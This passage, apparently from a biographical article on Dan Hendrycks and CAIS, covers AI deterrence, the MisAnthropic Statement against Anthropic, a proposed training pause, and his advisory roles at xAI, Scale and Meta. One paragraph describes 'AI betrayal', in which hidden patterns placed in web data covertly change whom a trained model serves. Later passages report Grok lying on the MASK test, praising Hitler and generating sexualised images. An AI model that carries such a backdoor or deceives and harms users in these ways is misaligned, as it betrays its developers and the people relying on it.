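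Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They argued mainly that states will have reasons to sabotage each other's projects whether or not anyone recommends it, so states would do better to discuss thresholds and improve monitoring beforehand than to improvise in a crisis. That is a good reason to prepare, but it leaves most of Arnold's difficulty unresolved, because a deterrent that works only when intelligence agencies judge a rival's research correctly could fail when it is most needed.

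In 2026, CAIS published a paper describing a form of deterrence that depends less on watching the rival. It relies on "AI betrayal", in which an adversary secretly changes whom an AI system serves. One method is to put text, images or code online with hidden patterns that influence any model trained on them. Developers collect so much of the internet that they can't reliably filter such material out. According to CAIS, a company that suspected its AI of disloyalty might hesitate to let it do research, because the AI could pass the disloyalty on to its successor. The drawback is that this deterrent works by making AI systems less trustworthy, and a government or company that ignored the danger would end up with the kind of system Hendrycks has warned about.

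*Superintelligence Strategy* also considered and rejected a moratorium on AI development. Hendrycks and his co-authors argued that armies want the same capabilities that would trigger a halt, and that without a way to verify compliance, each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. Twenty months later, Hendrycks was calling for a pause.

### Utilitarianism at AI companies

In 2026 Hendrycks also began to criticise the beliefs of people at AI companies. In *Suicidal Compassion* (Hendrycks, 2026), he warned that utilitarians at these companies imagine a cosmos full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to bring it about.

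Utilitarianism is the theory that the right action is the one that produces the most well-being, whoever enjoys it. If AI systems can feel pleasure, need far fewer resources than people and can be copied without limit, a universe of them might contain much more well-being than a universe of humans. Somebody who accepts all of this could think that the extra well-being justifies human extinction.

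The obvious utilitarian answer is that the theory recommends extreme caution. Nick Bostrom, whose book on superintelligence influenced Hendrycks, calculated in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth delaying the settlement of space by more than ten million years. But this does not fully answer the charge, because Bostrom defines existential risks as threats to intelligent life that began on Earth, and flourishing AIs would count as such life even if every human were dead. His calculation therefore supports caution, but not necessarily the preservation of humanity.

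The link between belief and conduct is the weaker part of the charge. Few people at these companies have publicly endorsed replacing humanity, and Hendrycks's own work from 2023 explains reckless development as a result of ordinary competition, which would be enough without such beliefs. The essay matters most if a company's leaders have some freedom to slow down, because otherwise their values make little difference.

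### The MisAnthropic Statement

Two months later, Hendrycks took up a similar theme against Anthropic. On 18 November 2026, the day before the company's shares began trading, CAIS and its allies published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and urges people to reject its "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good". Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had signed the 2023 statement. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #86* that the company raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, the largest stock market debut on record.

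CAIS made three charges in its announcement, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*:

- Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement while presenting it to investors as a core advantage.
- In February 2026 it weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that sets out when it will add safeguards or slow down, by dropping its unilateral commitments to pause.
- It lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

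More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November. They included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel laureate economist Oliver Hart, three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics, and Thomas Dietterich, with whom Hendrycks had created ImageNet-C. Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement for building AI as fast as possible, signed alongside leaders of PauseAI, which campaigns to stop it. Hendrycks said the signatories "disagree on almost everything" but were all alarmed by a company that had come to equate its own dominance with the good of humanity. As in 2023, people with opposite views on AI could all sign because the statement does not ask for any particular law.

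Anthropic has defended itself against similar criticism. When a departing researcher accused the company in September of "gambling with our lives", a spokesperson replied that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks, City AM reported in *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. The company also pointed to its tests for dangerous capabilities and its Responsible Scaling Policy. On the day of the listing, Amodei said that "an obsession with safety and public benefit" had been part of the company from the start, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026).

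These replies do little to answer the charges, because the spokesperson cited the same policy that CAIS accuses Anthropic of weakening. Anthropic has a better argument, which it has made for years: if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better for careful developers to lead than careless ones. A company that stops alone would lose its influence and might not slow anyone else down. Hendrycks can hardly dismiss the premise, because he also believes that competition puts cautious companies at a disadvantage. But he sees this as a reason for governments to halt the race, while Anthropic sees it as a reason to stay in.

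The evidence for the lobbying charge is mixed. Anthropic asked for substantial changes to SB 1047 in 2024, then concluded that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, while OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) found a leaked bill drafted by Anthropic stronger than a rival federal proposal in some ways and weaker in others. But he did not consider it clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so many state laws.

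On CheatBench, CAIS's own test of dishonesty, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had by far the best score. This result is compatible with CAIS's criticism, because a company can build comparatively honest models while pursuing a dangerous goal. But "not a safe AI company" is easy to misread as a claim that Anthropic is less safe than its competitors, which CheatBench does not support. CAIS singled out Anthropic because the company uses its reputation for safety to sell itself. Others object to that reputation for different reasons. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's social effects, complained that Anthropic's first safety policy had concentrated on future catastrophes at the expense of everyday harms, according to the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*. Critics had made the same objection to Hendrycks's statement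 in 2023.

### The call for a pause

On the day the statement appeared, Hendrycks spoke on a panel at the New York Times DealBook Summit, hours after he had stopped advising AI companies. He said that Anthropic had no safety plan, and he called for an indefinite pause on the largest training runs, according to Constantin's *DealBook AGI panel* (2026).

The pause would leave much of the industry running. Hendrycks would exempt narrow models, such as voice models and AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Companies could keep selling access to their existing models, and could use the time to make them more reliable, fix the weaknesses that let people bypass safeguards, and help repair the software behind critical infrastructure. He added that the leading companies, apart from Google, assign very few people to healthcare because their revenue comes from coding. If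 that is right, a pause would slow medical progress less than the companies' promises of cures suggest, although better general models might still help medical researchers elsewhere.

Hendrycks said he used to favour narrow technical rules, but the companies had blocked them for years, so "we're going to need a more blunt intervention". SB 1047 is an example of a blocked rule, though Newsom made the final decision. Hendrycks also thought the politics had shifted, because the midterm elections had shown how strongly voters felt about AI and politicians in Washington could now discuss a pause openly. Neither point solves the problem of verification that he had raised against a moratorium in 2025. An American law could bind American companies, but China would need some other reason to stop. The threat of sabotage might provide one if it were credible, and a pause and the threat of sabotage would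 then work together.

Max Hodak, who co-founded the brain-implant company Neuralink and now runs Science Corporation, told the panel that enforcing a ban on training domestically would require "an exhaustive surveillance state".

At first, inspectors could probably enforce a pause without watching everyone's computer, because the largest training runs need enormous data centres, which only a few companies can afford and which use conspicuous amounts of electricity. In AI Frontiers, the magazine that published Hendrycks's essay, Felix Choussat has made a similar case for an international slowdown. He proposes that the United States and China give auditors comprehensive access to the major AI companies, which would require no futuristic technology.

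Hodak's objection grows stronger the longer a pause lasts, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a training run that needs a giant data centre today would need about 1/180 as much computing in five years. Progress would probably slow during a pause, since researchers could no longer test ideas at the largest scale. But to hold capabilities where they were, regulators would still have to keep lowering the computing limit and inspect more and more organisations.

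The exemption for existing models creates another difficulty. Hendrycks worries most that AI systems will do the research that produces better AI systems, and companies could use their current models for that without starting a run above the limit. To prevent this, inspectors would have to know what companies use their computers for as well as how many they have. That is much more intrusive than counting chips, though still far from monitoring the whole population.

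## Roles at AI companies: xAI, Scale AI, Meta and Gray Swan AI

While running CAIS, Hendrycks advised xAI, Scale AI and Meta, and co-founded the security company Gray Swan AI. Outside advisers usually have a main job elsewhere. They give opinions that the company is free to ignore, and they don't vote on major decisions, such as who runs the company, as board members do.

| Company | Business | Hendrycks's role | Pay and shares |
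|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Elon Musk's AI company, which makes Grok | Safety adviser from July 2023 | $1 a year, no shares |
| Gray Swan AI | Security for AI systems | Co-founder, then unpaid adviser | Gave up his whole stake in July 2024 |
| Scale AI | Training data and tests for AI models | Adviser from November 2024 | $12 a year, no shares |
| Meta | Owner of Facebook and developer of the Muse models | Adviser, probably from mid-2025 or later | Unknown |

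### xAI

In 2021, while a doctoral student, Hendrycks predicted on an online forum that Musk would return to building advanced AI in 2023. Musk had co-founded OpenAI but left its board in 2018. Musk launched xAI in July 2023, and Hendrycks became its safety adviser.

Shortly before that, when reports of Musk's plans appeared, CAIS warned in its newsletter, which Hendrycks edited, that another competitor would probably leave developers with less time and attention for safety. Hendrycks then emailed Igor Babuschkin, a senior xAI employee, to ask how the company intended to approach safety, and TIME reported that this led to his recruitment. He did not meet Musk until late in the process. Hendrycks raised the problem of competition at their first meeting, and said that Musk "agreed we should not try to win the extinction race".

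He took a salary of $1 a year and no shares, to avoid conflicts of interest. The terms had not changed by April 2025, according to a biographical note from SCAI (2025), a Singapore conference on AI.

Early criticism of the appointment was mostly about his views. VentureBeat quoted Kyunghyun Cho, an AI researcher at New York University, who had complained the month before that talk of extinction was "sucking the air out of the room". Attention turned to his connections in 2024, when CAIS's advocacy arm was sponsoring SB 1047, the California safety bill. Quach (2024) pointed out in *AI safety bill driven by fears Trump would reverse efforts to rein in technology* that Hendrycks, one of the bill's chief backers, also advised Musk's xAI.

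Hendrycks probably did not back the bill to help xAI. He had argued for safety regulation in print before he joined the company, and the bill would have covered xAI's largest models. Musk endorsed it anyway that August.

### Gray Swan AI and the conflict-of-interest charge

Gray Swan sells tools that test AI models for weaknesses and protect them from attacks such as jailbreaks. Its other founders were Matt Fredrikson, Zico Kolter and Andy Zou of Carnegie Mellon University. All three had worked on the paper about bypassing GPT-4's guardrails, research that used CAIS's computing cluster, and Zou led the work on representation engineering. The company therefore grew out of research that Hendrycks had supported or done himself.

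Gray Swan launched publicly in July 2024, while California's legislature was considering SB 1047. Within days, the online magazine Pirate Wires accused Hendrycks of a possible conflict of interest. In *The Conflict of Interest at the Heart of CA's AI Bill*, Gorrell (2024) argued that Gray Swan's products seemed well placed to supply data for the outside audits the bill required. Gorrell also reported that CAIS set up its lobbying arm partly because Senator Wiener had contacted it.

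Gray Swan (2024) responded on 25 July that it had no position on SB 1047, would never become a compliance auditor, and was not designing its products to meet the bill's auditing requirements. It also announced that Hendrycks would give up his entire stake "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict" and stay on as an unpaid adviser. Hendrycks said the same on X and challenged the billionaire investors who opposed the bill to follow his example.

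Gray Swan's denial covers only part of the problem. Even if the company never audited anyone, a law requiring developers to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm would probably have led them to spend more on security, including on tools like Gray Swan's. Hendrycks therefore stood to gain from a bill his organisation was promoting. That doesn't mean his stake influenced him. He had argued for safety rules for years, and the case for the bill did not depend on who owned Gray Swan.

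His challenge to the investors was fair, since many of them had far more money in AI companies than he did. But their interests were already well known, and people expect investors to defend their investments. Hendrycks was speaking as the head of a charity, and he gave up his shares only after a journalist had written about them.

The stake may have been valuable. Astral Codex Ten, a blog by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, who supported SB 1047, said that Hendrycks gave away about $20 million of shares in an AI company after "trolls" used them to discredit his lobbying. That figure is a rough guide at best, because shares in a newly launched private company have no market price. Hendrycks gave up the shares about a month before the legislature voted, when the bill could still have become law.

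### Scale AI and Meta

Hendrycks joined Scale AI as an advisor that November. He said that he had no shares in the company and was paid $12 a year, compared with $1 at xAI, Goldman (2024) reported in *Elon Musk's xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI*. He also said that he and Scale had spent the previous year working together on research and on tests of models' safety and capabilities. In September, CAIS and Scale had begun collecting questions for Humanity's Last Exam.

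The appointment therefore formalised an existing partnership that was valuable to CAIS. Scale had money for prizes, a large workforce for checking data, and contacts throughout the industry. It also had a commercial interest in benchmarks, because it sells data to companies that want to improve their models. Its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Hendrycks a few months later.

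Wang is also Hendrycks's most likely link to Meta. In June 2025 Meta bought 49% of Scale for about $14 billion and hired Wang to lead its new Superintelligence Labs. Hendrycks probably became an adviser to Meta after that, though little is publicly known about his work there. An undated biography from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, mentions xAI and Scale but not Meta, which also suggests Meta came last. The Information's 2026 article *Inside Meta's Efforts to Ensure Its Upcoming 'Hatch' AI Agent Won't Go Rogue* listed him among its subjects.

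Meta was an odd fit for him in one respect, because it had opposed SB 1047. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has since argued that developers, rather than outside regulators, should set the pace of development.

In June 2026 Meta hired three founders of the security firm Virtue AI and members of their team, according to Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* (2026). One of the founders, Dawn Song, had been a doctoral adviser to Hendrycks. About three months later, Meta dismissed staff it had hired from Virtue. A spokesman blamed a clash of working styles and said Meta's safety work would continue, Jeon (2026) reported for the Korean news site iNews24. An outside adviser probably had little influence over Meta if it could so quickly dismiss people it had recruited to make its products safer.

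### The argument for advising

Hendrycks had warned that Musk's company would intensify competition, and he told TIME in 2023 that the warning still stood and that competitive pressures were "the largest risk factor". But he expected Musk's resources to make xAI a leading company whatever Hendrycks did, and he preferred to advise it on making its systems as safe as possible. He took almost no money so that he could stay independent.

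Hendrycks was right that xAI would become powerful. In 2024 it built one of the world's largest AI data centres in Memphis, Tennessee. In July 2025 it reported that a version of Grok 4 had scored 50.7% on the text-only questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a record at the time. Hendrycks's presence probably made little difference to this, although having a well-known safety researcher may have made the company look more responsible to recruits and the public.

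Anthropic starts from the same premise when it defends itself, but it trains frontier models and so adds to the competition it warns about. An adviser who works only on safety adds very little to that competition. Hendrycks could therefore accept the argument for his own advisory roles and reject it for Anthropic without contradicting himself, as long as his advice did some good.

There is some evidence that Hendrycks influenced xAI's approach to safety. The company published a draft risk management framework in February 2025 and a final version in August. The framework relies on several tests he helped create, including WMDP, which measures dangerous knowledge, and MASK, which measures lying. Other companies use some of the same tests, so xAI's use of them doesn't prove his influence, but a safety adviser with his background would be expected to suggest them.

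However, xAI set a low standard. Its framework allowed the release of a model that lied in fewer than half of the cases on MASK, so Grok 4 met the standard despite lying in 43% of them.

The rest of xAI's record is poor:

- It missed its own deadline of May 2025 for the final framework.
- It released Grok 4 that July without a safety report and published one only in August. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic called its conduct irresponsible. Hendrycks replied on X that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but outsiders could not yet see the results.
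- The day before that release, Grok had praised Hitler in posts on X. xAI apologised and blamed a change to the system's instructions.
- Around the start of 2026, Grok produced sexualised images of real people, including children, at users' request. Regulators in several countries opened investigations.

In its July 2025 safety index, the Future of Life Institute gave both xAI and Meta a D and Anthropic a C+, the highest grade of any company. xAI's Grok also did far worse than Anthropic's best model on Hendrycks's CheatBench.

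None of this shows how xAI would have behaved without him. It might have published no framework, and companies seldom reveal which advice they rejected. Hendrycks specializes in catastrophic risk, which has little to do with offensive posts. But publishing safety tests before a release falls within that specialty and is among the easiest things a company can do. If xAI would not do even that on time, his advice probably had little effect when it conflicted with a launch.

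Refusing money dealt with only one threat to his independence. An adviser who wants to remain influential has a reason to keep criticism private, because a company can stop listening to him at any time. For example, when other researchers attacked xAI over Grok 4, Hendrycks replied with a fact that defended the company. The fact was relevant, and he may have pressed xAI privately to publish the results, but outsiders could not tell. Joint research creates similar ties to a company, and they are harder to give up than equity.

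His roles may have softened what he said about particular companies, but they did not make him an advocate for the industry. He supported a bill that would have regulated xAI, published benchmark results that reflected poorly on xAI and Meta, and called for a pause that would stop the largest training runs at both companies.

### Leaving on the day of the statement

Hendrycks stopped advising AI companies on 18 November 2026. His reason was that companies are too constrained for an adviser to improve them much.

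This fits what he had always said about competition, that it can lead a company's leaders to reject an adviser's advice even when they agree with his whole argument. He knew this when he accepted the xAI post in 2023, but he hoped then that governments or international institutions would deal with competition while he worked on what a single company could control. He also considered the companies "potentially a bit of a distraction" from a military arms race, which he gave an 80% chance of ending in a catastrophe that could kill most or all of humanity. Three years later, the rules he wanted had mostly not been adopted, and xAI's record was a good reason to doubt that advice could replace them.

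The timing is harder to defend than the decision, because CAIS published *The MisAnthropic Statement* on the same day. xAI and Meta compete with Anthropic, and Meta owns nearly half of Scale. At the DealBook Summit, the moderator, Michael Barbaro, did tell the audience about Hendrycks's advisory work, according to Constantin.

Because he had resigned, Hendrycks was no longer advising Anthropic's rivals when he criticised it on stage. But CAIS must have spent some time drafting the statement and finding signatories, and he was presumably still advising the rivals then. CAIS also described its own part inconsistently. In a press release that day, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), CAIS said it had "joined" a coalition. Six days later, Hiscott and Hendrycks wrote in a newsletter that CAIS had led the statement. The difference matters because someone who runs a campaign against a company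 has more reason to disclose ties to its competitors than someone who only signs a statement.

There is little sign that he was acting on the rivals' behalf. He had no shares in xAI or Scale that could rise if Anthropic's fell. In its introduction, *The MisAnthropic Statement* also accuses Anthropic's rivals of racing to build superintelligence. Babuschkin, the xAI co-founder Hendrycks had emailed in 2023, signed it, but so did many people with no connection to any AI company.

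Even so, by the standard Hendrycks accepted in 2024, when he gave up his Gray Swan shares to avoid even the appearance of a conflict, he should have left before work on the statement began. The timing seems to have drawn much less criticism than the shares did. Readers can check most of the charges against Anthropic in public documents without trusting him. His ties to Anthropic's competitors matter most for the choice to single out one company in the week it went public, because that choice depended much more on CAIS's judgement.
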